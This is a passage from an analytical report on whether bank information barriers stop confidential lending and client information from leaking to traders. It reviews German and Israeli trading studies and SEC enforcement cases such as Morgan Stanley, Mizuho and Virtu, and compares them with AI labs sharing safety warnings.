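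Haselmann and colleagues ran a sharper test using loans that began or ended during the six years. The same bank trading the same company's shares did unusually well only while it was the main lender, with no detectable advantage after the relationship ended. If expertise explained the traders' success, some of it should have come before the loan and lasted after it, because traders who understand a company don't forget what they know when it repays.

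The effect was also about three times as large in the quarter after a bank made a substantial new loan as in other quarters of the same relationship. The traders therefore did best just after their colleagues had learned the most about the borrower, since German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before lending, and loan officers commonly meet the borrower to discuss it.

Another test used events that involved two companies, mostly mergers. Suppose a bank is the main lender to Company A, which secretly plans to buy Company B. The bank has no major loan to B, but its loan officers may learn of the bid when A asks for finance. Haselmann and colleagues found that such banks were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to make a suspicious trade in B's shares around the shared event. They were no more likely than others to do so around B's other events, which had nothing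 to do with A.

This makes it hard to argue that the traders were experts on Company B. They might still have been experts on Company A who guessed what it would buy next. The sample of shared events is also small, at 742 observations compared with more than 75,000 for the other events. The test alone would leave room for doubt. But experts on Company A should have kept trading its shares successfully after the loan ended, and the banks did not.

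These comparisons closely resemble the statistical test that Tuch proposed in 2014. Under that proposal, banks would have to publish the results, and a regulator could fine any bank that failed to rebut the inference that its barrier had leaked. Tuch pointed out that courts already accept statistical evidence in cases of systematic employment discrimination, where direct proof is also scarce. The German study suggests that regulators could run a version of the test with records they already collect.

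The German data don't show how banks behaved after 2017, but a separate study of currency trades covers 2019 to 2024.

### How a secret can travel through a trading limit

The simplest way for information to cross the wall is a conversation between a loan officer and a trader, perhaps after a meeting that staff from both sides attended. Haselmann and colleagues also investigated whether it passes through a bank's central risk managers, without the two talking directly. These managers have to know about the bank's loans and its trades, because both could lose money if the same company got into trouble. German rules that implement the international Basel standards require them to oversee the whole bank, on both sides of the wall.

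Suppose a bank's trading desk has a large short position in a borrower's shares, so it will profit if the price falls. The bank's loan officers learn that the borrower is about to receive a generous takeover offer. A risk manager who hears about the offer can see that the desk will probably lose a lot of money. The manager can't tell the traders about the offer but has to limit the bank's losses. If the manager lowers the desk's limit for those shares, the traders must buy some back. They may also wonder why the limit changed, and the most likely reason is that someone senior at the bank expects the price to rise.

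Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they looked for the trades that such interventions would produce. They calculated each bank's position fifteen days before an unscheduled event that moved the price by more than 2%, then measured the bank's trades over the next two weeks. The figures below show how much more main lenders bought or sold than other banks, in hundredths of 1% of the company's shares. For a company worth €2 billion, a figure of 0.81 would mean an average of about €160,000 of shares.

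| Bank's existing position | Before good news | Before bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Bought 0.81 | No clear difference |
| Long (owned the shares) | Bought 0.16 | Sold 0.25 |
| None | Bought 0.04 (weak evidence) | No clear difference |

The largest responses came from banks whose existing position was about to lose money. They bought back shorted shares before good news and sold shares they owned before bad news. Risk managers would produce this pattern if they changed limits because of what they knew about borrowers.

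A loan officer's tip to a trader with a losing position would do the same. Limits also don't explain well why banks that already owned the shares bought more before good news, because a lower limit makes a trader reduce a position. Unless risk managers were also relaxing limits before good news, some of the information probably reached traders another way. Haselmann and colleagues call the evidence consistent with the risk-management channel but don't treat it as proof.

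The two sets of rules create a real problem, whatever share of the leaks it explains. Financial stability rules require someone to combine information from lending and trading and then act on it, while insider trading rules require the bank to keep lending information from the traders. A risk manager could follow both to the letter, say nothing improper, and still reveal something to the traders by changing a number. Anyone at an AI lab who had read a rival's warning and also allocated computing power to research projects would be in much the same position.

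Moving the traders into another company may not help if the same risk managers still oversee both companies. A German law of 2013 required banks with very large trading businesses to move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016, but it left risk management centralized. Haselmann and colleagues found similar evidence of informed trading before and after the law. This is only weak evidence that separation fails, since the law had broad exemptions and the data end eighteen months after the deadline. It does suggest that judging a legal separation requires looking at who makes decisions on both sides.

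### Signs that traders hid what they were doing

If a barrier works, traders have no reason to handle a borrower's shares differently from any other company's. But Haselmann and colleagues found that main lenders tended to build suspicious positions from many small trades instead of a few large ones. When banks used an unusually large number of transactions, main lenders were about 10 percentage points more likely than other banks to make a suspicious trade, even after allowing for the size of the position. The pattern also appeared when the researchers followed the same bank's trades in the same company's shares, so the bank's habits changed when the lending relationship began or ended.

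Traders may split up large trades to hide them, since large trades are more likely to attract a regulator's attention. But a large order can also push up the price before the buyer has finished, and a trader with a valuable tip would want to avoid that even if no regulator were watching. Neither motive easily explains why traders without a tip would change how they trade when another department made a loan.

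The main lenders' advantage also disappeared before events that moved the share price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions in BaFin's annual reports for 2012 to 2017 involved price moves above 10%. Haselmann and colleagues infer that traders avoided the events most likely to get them caught. Some of the largest shocks may instead have surprised the borrowers' own managers, so the bank would have had no secret to leak. The estimate for these events also comes from a smaller sample, so the split trades are better evidence of concealment.

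Concealment suggests that traders used secrets deliberately. A trader who knew about a coming profit warning would have had a strong reason to disguise the trades, while a trader who was merely obeying a lower risk limit would have had little. The risk-limit theory allows for accidental leaks, and the same bank could have had both accidental leaks and deliberate use.

Other traders seem to have suspected that the banks knew something. Buyers and sellers are anonymous on an exchange, but in an over-the-counter trade each side knows who the other is. Haselmann and colleagues compared the price a main lender got with that of a recent trade in the same shares that involved no main lender, typically about twelve seconds earlier. By this measure, main lenders paid about one cent more per share when they bought over the counter than when they bought on an exchange, and received about one cent less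 when they sold. One cent is more than a fifth of the normal gap between buying and selling prices. Before important good news, the lenders also did more of their buying on exchanges, where they were anonymous.

Those trading with a bank were charging for the risk that confidential information had crossed its internal barrier. AI labs that share safety information don't set a price for it, so a lab that distrusts a rival's barrier can protect itself mainly by telling the rival less.

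### What earlier studies found

Economists had found signs of similar leaks before they had the German records. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, examined mutual funds that belonged to the same financial group as a bank. After the bank lent to a company, these funds increased their holdings of that company's shares far more than other funds did. Those holdings returned up to 1.6% a month more than the funds' holdings in similar companies that had not borrowed from the bank.

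Most of the funds that did this were located near the lending bank. They also tended to belong to young, small and poorly performing fund families, which had the most to gain from a tip. Massa and Rehman concluded that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintance, which an access log would not record.

Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, identified who received a secret and when. They studied loans funded by groups of lenders that included investment funds and other institutions. To change the interest rate on such a loan, the borrower typically needs every lender's consent, so it holds a private conference call to explain its finances. Many of the institutions on the call also trade shares. After these renegotiations, their trades in the borrower's shares outperformed by about 5.4%, annualized.

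Ivashina and Sun compared these trades with other investors' trades in the same shares and with the same institutions' trades in other shares. This controls for general skill fairly well, because a talented fund manager should also do well in companies that haven't just held a private call. The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2007 draft of the paper, they had put it at 8.8%. They also described the institutions' barriers as mostly paper procedures, which were weaker than the physical separation and formal wall-crossings that banks used.

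Stock analysts publish their opinions, which provides a different kind of evidence. *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?* (Martin and Chen, 2011) tested whether a bank's analysts became better at forecasting a company's earnings after the bank lent it money. It compared these forecasts with the same analysts' forecasts for companies that hadn't borrowed from the bank, and with other analysts' forecasts for the same borrower. The bank's analysts improved by about 17% of the average forecasting error.

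Analysts improved only when their bank was the lead arranger, the lender that organises the loan and usually deals most closely with the borrower, and not when it had only contributed money. Industry knowledge alone would not explain this difference, since analysts can have it whether or not their bank leads the loan. The improvement was also concentrated among borrowers with bad news, which companies have more reason to keep quiet about.

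Of these cases, the analysts' is the closest to that of a researcher at an AI lab. Information leaked from another department improved their professional judgement, and nobody had to place an illegal trade for it to be useful. Martin and Chen could detect the improvement because they could compare each forecast with the earnings the company later announced, but there is no such measure for a research director's choices.

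### The study that found little

In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) used more detailed data, trading records from individual brokers, to look for investors who exploited their connections to investment banks. They checked connections through takeover advice, share issues and loans, and found little evidence that the banks' clients had traded on inside information. They concluded that institutions are reluctant to use such information "in traceable manners".

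Their result seriously challenged the earlier work, much of which relied on quarterly reports of what investors owned. A quarterly report can show that a fund bought a company's shares in the spring, but not whether it bought them the day before a takeover announcement or a month after. Griffin and colleagues could examine short-term trading much more closely. Researchers can also test many possible connections between banks and investors, and journals may be more likely to publish one test that seems to reveal a leak than ten that don't. The problem with quarterly data matters less for the analysts' forecasts, which don't depend on records of who owned shares.

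Haselmann and colleagues answer the challenge mainly by looking at different trades. Griffin and colleagues had studied clients' trades and market-making, which means standing ready to buy or sell shares for others. The German study had records of the trades banks classed as proprietary, meaning those made for their own profit, and the leak showed up there. When Haselmann and colleagues looked separately at client trades and at market-making, they too found only small effects that could have been chance.

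On this evidence, both studies can be right, because a bank that trades for itself keeps the profit and no outsider has to know, whereas tipping off a client carries a legal risk and earns perhaps some commission or goodwill. The tendency to use many small trades also fits Griffin and colleagues' suggestion that institutions avoid leaving a trail. But the failure to find leaks to clients is little reassurance about AI labs, because they would benefit from a leak themselves.

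Another German study shows that researchers can miss a leak if they check only the advising bank's own trades. Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Communication Among Banks*, examined proprietary trades by 37 banks around takeovers from 2010 to 2016. Like Griffin and colleagues, they found that banks advising takeover targets did not buy the targets' shares before the announcement. But other banks with close business ties to the target's adviser, measured by how often the two banks had lent together, bought more of the target's shares in the thirty days before the news. Close ties to the buyer's adviser made no such difference.

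The two advisers had different incentives. Early buying pushes up the target's share price, so the buyer may have to offer more. That helps the target's shareholders, whom the target's adviser represents, and hurts the buyer. Bittner and colleagues found that buyers did pay more when connected banks had bought early, and that the deals were no less likely to succeed. They interpret the pattern as an exchange of favours, in which the adviser tips off a bank that matters to its lending business.

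They infer the tips from trades and didn't observe any tips directly. Their trade records come from BaFin, as do those of Haselmann and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent. But if the inference about tips is correct, a regulator who examined only the adviser's own trades would have concluded that the adviser's barrier had held.

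## Did walls hold once regulators began to punish weak ones?

The best evidence that an information barrier can work comes from trading in the Israeli shekel. Banks' currency dealers buy from and sell to customers, so they learn what large investors are doing before the rest of the market does. An investment fund in the same banking group could use that information to trade ahead of everyone else. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) examined about 21 million currency trades from January 2019 to March 2024 and found no sign that dealers had shared such information with these funds.

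The records come from the Bank of Israel and cover nearly every shekel trade. They name both sides and include 46 banking groups and 7,775 funds, most of them independent of any bank. Israeli law stops a holding company from owning both a dealer and another kind of investment firm, so Israeli regulators have no such barriers to enforce. The study examines barriers at foreign banks that also do business in the United States, where the SEC can fine them. The data is more trustworthy because these banks report suspicious trades to the Bank of Israel rather than to the authority that would punish them.

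### How the test works

Lee and colleagues explain their method with a hypothetical example in which Goldman Sachs's dealer makes a shekel trade on a Tuesday that is bigger than 99.9% of its other trades. Firms tend to make their largest trades when they have their most valuable information, so the dealer probably knows something worth passing on. If it tells its sister fund at Goldman, that fund should trade more than usual on Tuesday or soon afterwards.

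The sister fund might also trade more because of public news, so the test compares it with unrelated funds, which don't belong to Goldman and never trade with its dealer. Suppose the sister fund and the unrelated funds each normally trade $4 million a day. If they all trade $6 million on Tuesday, the likely cause is public news. If the unrelated funds trade $6 million but the sister fund trades $9 million, the extra $3 million suggests a leak. The comparison covers eleven trading days, from five before the large trade to five after it.

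Another possible explanation is that the dealer and its sister fund subscribe to the same research and act on it separately. In that case, the fund would sometimes act first, and its trading would rise in the days before the dealer's large trade, but it did not.

A test that finds no leaks may be bad at finding them, so Lee and colleagues also tried it where they expected information to spread. They first looked at client funds, which regularly trade with the dealer, because earlier research had found that dealers share information with such clients. They left out any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the next five days, since those trades would have raised the client's volume even without a leak. They also looked at pairs of sister funds. Banks put barriers between their dealers and their funds but not between the funds themselves, so these pairs may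 show how members of a banking group behave without barriers.

### What the trades showed

The estimates below are in standard deviations, which measure a change against how much a fund's trading normally varies from day to day. They come from the December 2024 version of the paper.

| Funds compared with unrelated funds | Rise in trading |
|---|---|
| Sister funds, after a large trade by a dealer behind the barrier | None detectable |
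| Client funds, after a large trade by their dealer | 0.76 |
| Sister funds, after a large trade by another fund in the group | 1.8 |

The contrast between clients and sister funds held in both calm periods and crises. The study covers the start of the Covid pandemic and the Hamas attack of October 2023, when early knowledge of a large shekel order could have been especially valuable.

The estimate for sister funds does not rule out a sizeable leak, since it excludes only rises above 0.53, about 70% of the rise among clients. Lee and colleagues got more precise results when they reversed the test and looked at how dealers reacted to large trades by funds. Dealers that regularly traded with the fund raised their volume by 0.18, while any rise among sister dealers was below about 0.08.

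The result for pairs of sister funds is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that dealers and funds would share a lot of information if banks removed the barriers. But funds in one group may have the same managers, or a central desk that places orders for several of them on the same day. Their trading would then rise together without anyone passing on a tip, and trading on the days before the large trade would look normal. They reduced this problem by setting aside funds that used the same dealers and by checking funds of different sizes and strategies separately, but neither step rules out a shared manager. The result for client funds is therefore better evidence that the test can detect a leak.

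### Punishing a weak barrier

Lee and colleagues credit regulators with making the barriers hold. They say that rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, including the Dodd-Frank Act, made a weak barrier an offence in itself, and that the SEC began to enforce this in 2018, when it settled with Mizuho Securities, the American brokerage arm of a Japanese bank.

A weak barrier is much easier to prove than the misuse of a secret because, as Tuch noted, conversations leave no trace and skill or luck can explain a good trade. The SEC can punish a firm for a weak barrier without finding an illegal trade. Under the U.S. Code, it can also penalise a firm for an employee's insider trading, but only if the firm knowingly or recklessly neglected its procedures and that neglect "substantially contributed to or permitted" the offence.

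The Mizuho case involved companies buying back their own shares. A company usually announces a buyback programme in advance but doesn't say on which days it will buy. Mizuho's International Desk handled these orders, and the firm's written policy barred traders on one desk from seeing another desk's orders. The SEC (2018) found that from about December 2012 to December 2014, the International Desk described the orders to the head execution trader on the US Desk almost every morning. He could also open the International Desk's order system from his workstation. The desks were on the same floor, close enough for staff to overhear each other.

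Mizuho's head trader told his sales traders about companies' buyback orders, and on several occasions they told hedge funds. The sales traders described the orders as "zero plus" or "tick sensitive", which clients understood to mean a buyback. In January 2014 one company ordered buybacks of a million shares a day for four days, between 7.6% and 9.9% of all trading in its stock, and Mizuho's traders told at least two hedge funds. The traders could not plausibly say they were looking for sellers, because outside brokers' algorithms executed more than 99.8% of the buyback trades.

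The SEC did not allege that anyone had traded illegally on this information. It censured Mizuho and fined it $1.25 million for failing to maintain and enforce its own policies. Mizuho settled without admitting or denying the findings. It had already cut off the head trader's access, moved buyback orders to a desk on another floor, and told staff there to follow wall-crossing procedures before sharing an order.

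The settlement illustrates the approach, but the approach is older. According to the SEC's order, Dodd-Frank only renumbered the rule. The rule dates from the 1988 Act, and the order cites decisions under it going back to 1994, including a 2006 settlement with Morgan Stanley over surveillance. After a 2014 case against the brokerage Monness, Crespi, Hardt & Co., a commentary on Mondaq warned firms that the SEC needed no underlying insider trading violation to bring such a case. Jaeger (2015) reported a $15 million settlement with Citigroup over weak procedures, twelve times what Mizuho later paid. In 2023, the SEC charged the trading firm Virtu without alleging any trading on secrets, according to Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023).

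The rule was already in force when Massa and Rehman, and Ivashina and Sun, found signs of leaks among American lenders and investors, so its existence can't explain why the currency dealers kept their secrets. Regulators may have started to punish weak barriers more often or more severely, and Lee and colleagues describe large fines as routine, but $1.25 million is a small sum for a bank with a trading business.

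In August 2023 the SEC settled with Mizuho again, this time over business messages that the firm had failed to keep. The failures were "widespread and longstanding" and extended to senior staff. NYU Law's *Mizuho Securities USA LLC* lists the penalty as $25 million, twenty times the fine for letting buyback orders leak. The penalty was for poor record-keeping, whatever the messages were about, but such fines also help to enforce barriers, because compliance staff can't check conversations that the firm hasn't kept.

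They also reveal a gap in the banks' controls during the years Lee and colleagues studied, because employees who were sending unrecorded messages could have sent secrets the same way. Some leaks don't need a message. *Turning a blind eye* (2020), an anthropological study of large New York investment banks, found that some people crossed barriers through unspoken exchanges that were not in themselves illegal. Trading data are valuable here because they can reveal a leak however the information travelled.

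### Why the results differ from Germany's

The German study found leaks and the shekel study did not, but they looked at different things.

| | Haselmann and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2017 | 2019 to 2024 |
| Market | Shares of German companies | Shekels against other currencies |
| Who the barrier separates | Loan officers and the bank's own traders | Currency dealers and investment funds |
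| Typical secret | A borrower's coming announcement | A customer's large order, or the dealer's own analysis |
| How long the secret is useful | Often weeks | About a week at most |
| Main regulator | BaFin | SEC |
| Sign of a leak | Buying before good news or selling before bad | More trading around another firm's large trade |

Lee and colleagues suggest in a footnote that timing could explain the difference, because the United States was still phasing in Dodd-Frank between 2012 and 2017. That explanation seems weak, because the German study was about banks trading German shares under BaFin's supervision, and an American statute would have affected them at most indirectly. Germany also had its own reform in those years, and the signs of informed trading persisted after it.

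Lee and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from after the crisis reforms, a 2022 study by Kondor and Pintér. It found that funds made more money when a larger share of their sister dealers' trades was with well-connected clients, as they might if the dealers were passing on what those clients knew. Higher profits are a less direct sign of a leak than a fund's reaction to one particular trade, but the study is a reason to doubt that the reforms stopped every leak from dealers to funds.

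The two sets of banks also had different incentives. In Germany, the leaks showed up in trades that banks made for their own profit. When a fund trades well, most of the gain goes to its investors, while the bank benefits through fees and reputation. A dealer would have less reason to tip off a sister fund than a loan officer would to tip off the bank's own traders. This could explain at least some of the difference, even if enforcement was no better.

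### Would the test have caught slow, small trades?

German banks tended to build their positions through many small trades, starting as much as four weeks before the news, according to Haselmann and colleagues. The shekel test would catch some of this because it adds up everything a fund trades in a day. A fund could not hide a large purchase by splitting it into small trades on the same day. But a fund that spread the purchase over a month would raise its volume only slightly on any one day, and most of the extra trading would fall outside the eleven-day window.

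Lee and colleagues chose the window because exchange rates reflect private information within about a week, so a trader who waited longer to use a tip would gain little from it. The window is reasonable for currencies, but it can't show whether a barrier would contain a secret that stays valuable for longer. News of a coming profit warning can stay valuable for weeks, and a rival lab's unreleased model for months.

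The focus on exceptionally large trades is a bigger limitation. Lee and colleagues reason that if dealers keep quiet when their information is most valuable, they are unlikely to share it when it is worth less. The German evidence suggests that people may keep quiet about the most valuable information and still share the rest, since main lenders had no advantage before the biggest news, which was the most likely to lead to a prosecution. If dealers were also trying to avoid attention, they would leak on ordinary days and keep quiet after an enormous trade.

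The German pattern weakens the argument from large trades but does not overturn it, for two reasons. First, client funds reacted strongly to the same large trades, so dealers seem to have been willing to talk on those days, at least to outsiders. Second, when Lee and colleagues repeated the test using small and medium-sized trades, even the clients did not react, which suggests that those trades carried little information worth leaking.

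The test could also miss a tip that changed what a fund did without changing how much it traded. Suppose a fund plans to buy $5 million of shekels, hears from its sister dealer that the price is about to fall, and sells $5 million instead. Its trading volume for the day stays the same. Haselmann and colleagues would have noticed the switch, because they recorded whether banks traded in the right direction.

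Occasional leaks are even harder to detect in an average. In Germany, tips could have accounted for about one in twelve of the relevant trades. If dealers leaked one in twelve of their large trades and sister funds reacted as strongly as clients, the average rise would be about 0.06 standard deviations, which the study could not have distinguished from zero. Even if dealers leaked half of their large trades, the average rise would be about 0.38, still below the 0.53 that the study can rule out. The study is evidence against routine sharing, but dealers could have tipped off their sister funds fairly often without being detected.

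### Firms with no reason to talk

Dealers in the study traded about $2.8 billion a day with funds outside their own group, but in more than five years they made four trades with their sister funds, worth a total of $5.51.

A barrier is much easier to maintain under those conditions. Lee and colleagues describe a typical one as including separate entrances, soundproof walls, and monitored and recorded communications. If the two sides also have no business to do together, any contact is a warning sign, and compliance staff don't have to judge which conversations are proper. But Mizuho's policy called for a barrier between its two desks even though they were in the same division and on the same floor. A German bank's risk managers have to know about both its loans and its trades.

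An AI lab could probably separate its sales team much as the dealers were separated, because salespeople don't need to read a rival's account of a jailbreak. It could not do the same with the researchers who train its models, because some of them have to fix the weakness. The shekel study therefore supports restrictions that cut people off from the information completely. It gives much less support for a barrier with regular exceptions, and none for relying on people to use what they know for only one purpose.

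### Did the punishment make the difference?

No study has isolated the effect of enforcement. The shekel data begin in January 2019, about five months after the Mizuho settlement, so they can't show whether dealers were leaking to sister funds before the settlement. They also include no banks beyond the SEC's reach for comparison, since every banking group in the sample is active in the United States.

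The rule that Mizuho broke also fits the currency market poorly. It requires firms to guard against misuse of information in violation of securities law, which does not generally treat a currency as a security. Lee and colleagues reply that the SEC's jurisdiction covers everything these banks do. A bank that has built separate offices and recorded phone lines for its securities business may well use them for currencies too. But then the threat of a fine affects currency trading indirectly, through habits and buildings that the bank might have kept anyway.

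The behaviour of the client funds also fits poorly with the enforcement explanation. Mizuho's traders got into trouble partly for telling hedge funds about other customers' orders. Yet dealers in the shekel market seem to have kept sharing information with their clients after that settlement, and hedge funds reacted more than twice as strongly as other clients. Any fear of the SEC that kept dealers from talking to their sister funds did not stop them from talking to customers. This may be because dealers win business by talking to customers but gain little by talking to a fund they never trade with.

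The two research teams have not settled their disagreement. The July 2026 revision of the German study does not cite the shekel study. Daniel Nathan's CV from that month lists *China Walls* as a working paper, along with a follow-up in progress on barriers and liquidity in crises (Nathan, 2026). To measure the effect of punishment, researchers would need to compare how a bank's trades changed after its own fine with how trades changed at similar banks that regulators had not punished.

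## How have walls failed in the cases regulators brought?

Trading data can show that information got through a barrier, but seldom how. Regulators can obtain a firm's emails and calls and question its staff, so their cases show much more clearly how particular barriers failed. One of the largest cases ended in January 2024, when Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million. The SEC (2024) had charged that the head of one of the bank's desks told hedge funds about clients' planned share sales, and that the bank had failed to enforce its information barriers.

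### Leaks that won business

The desk bought large blocks of shares from investors such as private equity firms and resold them at a slightly higher price. Sellers want these deals kept secret because the share price tends to fall once other investors know that a large block is about to be sold. The bank's main risk is that the price drops before it can resell the shares.

From 2018 to 2021, Pawan Passi, who ran the desk, and a senior colleague reduced that risk by telling favoured hedge funds about sales in advance. The funds sold the shares short, and Passi then let them buy shares from the block to cover their short positions. The funds could profit if the price fell, and the bank could make sellers a more competitive offer because it knew it had buyers. The SEC counted 28 such trades, which earned the bank about $138 million.

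The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) gives the timing of one leak. At 1:35 pm on 19 March 2019, an investment company emailed Passi about selling up to 43 million shares in Invitation Homes, and thanked Passi for keeping the discussion confidential. In the same minute, Passi phoned a hedge fund manager in London. The fund sold short about $22 million of the shares that afternoon, and the price fell 1.3% between 2:10 pm and the close. Morgan Stanley then bought all 43 million shares at just below the closing price and made about $3.4 million. If the price had held and the bank had offered the same discount, the seller would have received roughly $13 million more, though nobody can say how much of the fall the leak caused.

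This information did not have to cross an internal barrier to reach the hedge funds, because Passi's desk was on the side of the bank that handled clients' secrets. Passi had to know that the shares were for sale in order to buy them. The bank's policy clearly prohibited the leaks, and Passi received training on it every year. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement with Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024), the bank got a lower fine because it had "an effective compliance and ethics program" at the time. An AI lab could also write good rules, train everyone in them, and still depend on the honesty of the few people who have to read a rival's warning.

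A separate failure involved the bank's own traders, whom Passi's desk consulted about how to price blocks. When the shares were to be registered with the SEC for the sale, the desk followed the wall-crossing procedure, which barred the traders it consulted from dealing in those shares. The desk typically skipped this procedure for unregistered sales. The SEC found that the trading division had sold shares short while the desk was discussing blocks of the same shares with sellers.

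In one such case, the bank's monitoring produced an alert. A reviewer looked at it almost a year later and concluded that trading on the secret was "not possible" because the block sale had taken place after the market closed. But the desk had been negotiating the sale while the market was open. The SEC found that the bank had not checked properly, but did not find that the traders had used what they knew.

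Morgan Stanley said the matter centered on two employees who broke its rules, according to Banking Dive. This explains the calls to hedge funds better than it explains the problem with the traders, because the desk usually skipped the wall-crossing for unregistered sales. The bank admitted less to prosecutors than the SEC found, accepting responsibility for false promises of confidentiality to sellers in sixteen trades. Passi also admitted the conduct, in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that deferred prosecution for six months, and paid the SEC a $250,000 penalty.

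Morgan Stanley had used its barrier as a selling point. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as accurate, an employee told one seller that the bank did all its pricing without consulting its traders, and that other banks caused leaks by consulting theirs. The employees who made such pitches did not know what Passi was doing. A lab's safety staff could likewise be sincere but wrong when they assure a rival that its information will stay with them.

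### A database with a shared password

Virtu Americas, a brokerage, also assured its customers that it kept trading for its own profit separate from the orders it carried out for large institutions. The SEC (2023) alleged that for about fifteen months from January 2018, practically anyone at the firm, including proprietary traders, could open a database of customers' completed trades, because staff widely shared two generic usernames and passwords. A trader who saw that a large customer had been buying all day could guess that it would buy more the next day, and buy first.

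The SEC alleged that this created a risk of misuse, but did not allege that any trader had misused the data. A shared password also makes misuse hard to investigate, because everyone who used it would appear in a log under the same username. The SEC's announcement does not say whether Virtu had another way to identify who had looked at the data.

The SEC also accused Virtu Americas and its parent company, Virtu Financial, of misleading customers about the barrier. In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss those claims, without deciding whether they were true. The SEC, whose leadership had changed since it brought the case, later dropped them. Under the final judgment of December 2025, Virtu Americas paid $2.5 million over its weak procedures, without admitting or denying the allegations, and its parent paid nothing, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025).

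The court hearing also showed how little guidance judges had given on barriers. Lawyers for both sides agreed that there were no directly relevant earlier court decisions on the rule that requires barriers, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The rule was then almost 36 years old. Firms have tended to settle, so the SEC's orders are the main guide to how good a barrier has to be. Those orders reflect what a firm was willing to accept as well as what happened.

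Merrill Lynch had a cruder version of Virtu's problem. It broadcast customers' orders to its traders over an office loudspeaker known as a squawk box, and had no written policy on who could listen. Outside day traders paid some of its retail brokers to leave an open phone line beside the speaker so that they could hear large orders and trade ahead of them. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) puts the firm's 2009 penalty at $7 million. The brokers had no business need to hear the orders, so Merrill Lynch could have cut them off without harming its legitimate work, which Morgan Stanley could not have done with Passi.

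### Rules with gaps in them

At Goldman Sachs, the risk came from scheduled meetings. From 2006 to 2011, the bank's share analysts met its traders in weekly "huddles" to discuss trading ideas, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, SEC Fine Goldman $22M for Trading Huddles* (2012). InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims* reports that analysts also called about 180 hedge funds and other investment clients. Goldman chose these clients because they paid it a lot in trading commissions, much as Merrill Lynch had favoured its best customers in 1966.

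For two years Goldman had no specific rules for huddles. It then told analysts not to reveal unpublished research or hint at changes to their ratings, but the SEC found that they still did. In April 2008 an analyst drafted a report upgrading a company from "neutral" to "buy", highlighted the company at a huddle, and formally recommended the upgrade later that day. Goldman published the new rating four days later.

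The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a rating within five business days of discussing the company at a huddle, according to Barrack and colleagues. Analysts naturally talk about the companies they are working on, so that number would mean more with a comparison. But Goldman's own checks could not have shown whether analysts leaked rating changes. Compliance staff attended only some of the huddles, and the staff who monitored trades did not know which companies had been discussed. They eventually relied on software that did not flag suspicious trades with profits below $650,000. The SEC (2012) charged Goldman with having inadequate procedures for the risk of leaks. Goldman paid $22 million without admitting or denying the findings, half to the SEC and half to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator.

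Deutsche Bank barred its analysts from sharing "research in process" but defined the term too narrowly. It applied only once an analyst had definitely decided to publish a report and had developed a thesis for it. Analysts used this gap to share new ideas with customers while they were still drafting. The bank paid $9 million in 2016 over this and other weaknesses. A lab would leave a similar gap if its rules covered a rival's written warning but not the ideas a researcher had while reading it.

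Marathon Asset Management's restrictions started too late. Marathon invests in the debt of struggling companies, and in 2020 it joined a committee of investors who had lent to one of them. The committee hired a financial adviser, which signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in October and began to receive nonpublic information. Marathon put off signing an agreement itself because it wanted to keep trading. Its analysts spoke to the adviser on many calls and discussed strategy with the Marathon trader who was buying the company's bonds.

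Marathon had acquired bonds with a face value of about €35 million by the end of August. It added another €94 million before 5 November, when it signed its own agreement and stopped trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P* (2024) faults Marathon for having no procedure for checking how such an adviser handled secrets. It does not find that the adviser passed on any secrets or that Marathon misused them. Before November, notes in the adviser's reports described the contents as public information, information from the company, and the adviser's own assumptions. Marathon paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

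Of these cases, Marathon's most resembles an exchange between AI labs, because competing investors worked together on a shared problem through an intermediary. Researchers at different labs often know each other, and one who discusses a problem with a counterpart may learn the useful part before the formal notice arrives and any restriction applies.

### Executives who saw both sides

A barrier between two departments doesn't keep information from a person who has a role in both. Some partners at the consultancy McKinsey also sat on the committee that oversaw investments at its investment affiliate, MIO. They could learn about clients' unannounced financial results, mergers and planned bankruptcy filings through their consulting work, and could also see the holdings and investment plans of MIO's funds. MIO's policies classed these partners as "above the wall" and allowed them to have both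 kinds of information, according to A&O Shearman's *Consulting Firm Settles Allegations That It Had Inadequate Procedures*. The SEC found that MIO had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in companies that McKinsey was advising.

Paul Hastings' *SEC Charges Adviser With Section 204A Violation for Failing to Maintain MNPI* (2021) describes what appears to be the same case, without naming the adviser. It says the SEC alleged that the adviser had barriers for other staff but no procedures for the senior people who ratified its investment decisions. In their 2012 review of nineteen brokerages, SEC staff had found that some monitored other staff but not executives, who had the most power to act on confidential information.

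### Conversations that nobody recorded

The 2012 review is a useful check on the enforcement cases because examiners looked at how firms ran their barriers whether or not anyone had misused a secret. The SEC examined six of the largest brokerages, and FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange examined the other thirteen. The examiners found that firms had improved since a similar report in 1990. Training was more formal, firms kept better records of wall-crossings, and compliance staff had much more say over which companies went on the watch list.

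Informal contact was still a weak point. According to Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*, firms considered conversations between the two sides of the wall too numerous to write down, so they relied on general prohibitions and on staff to report themselves. Some firms checked the senders and recipients of emails but not the contents, and some did not monitor internal chat rooms. Some had put glass walls around confidential areas, which let people outside see in. Examiners also found that firms did not systematically review employees' moves from confidential work to trading or sales.

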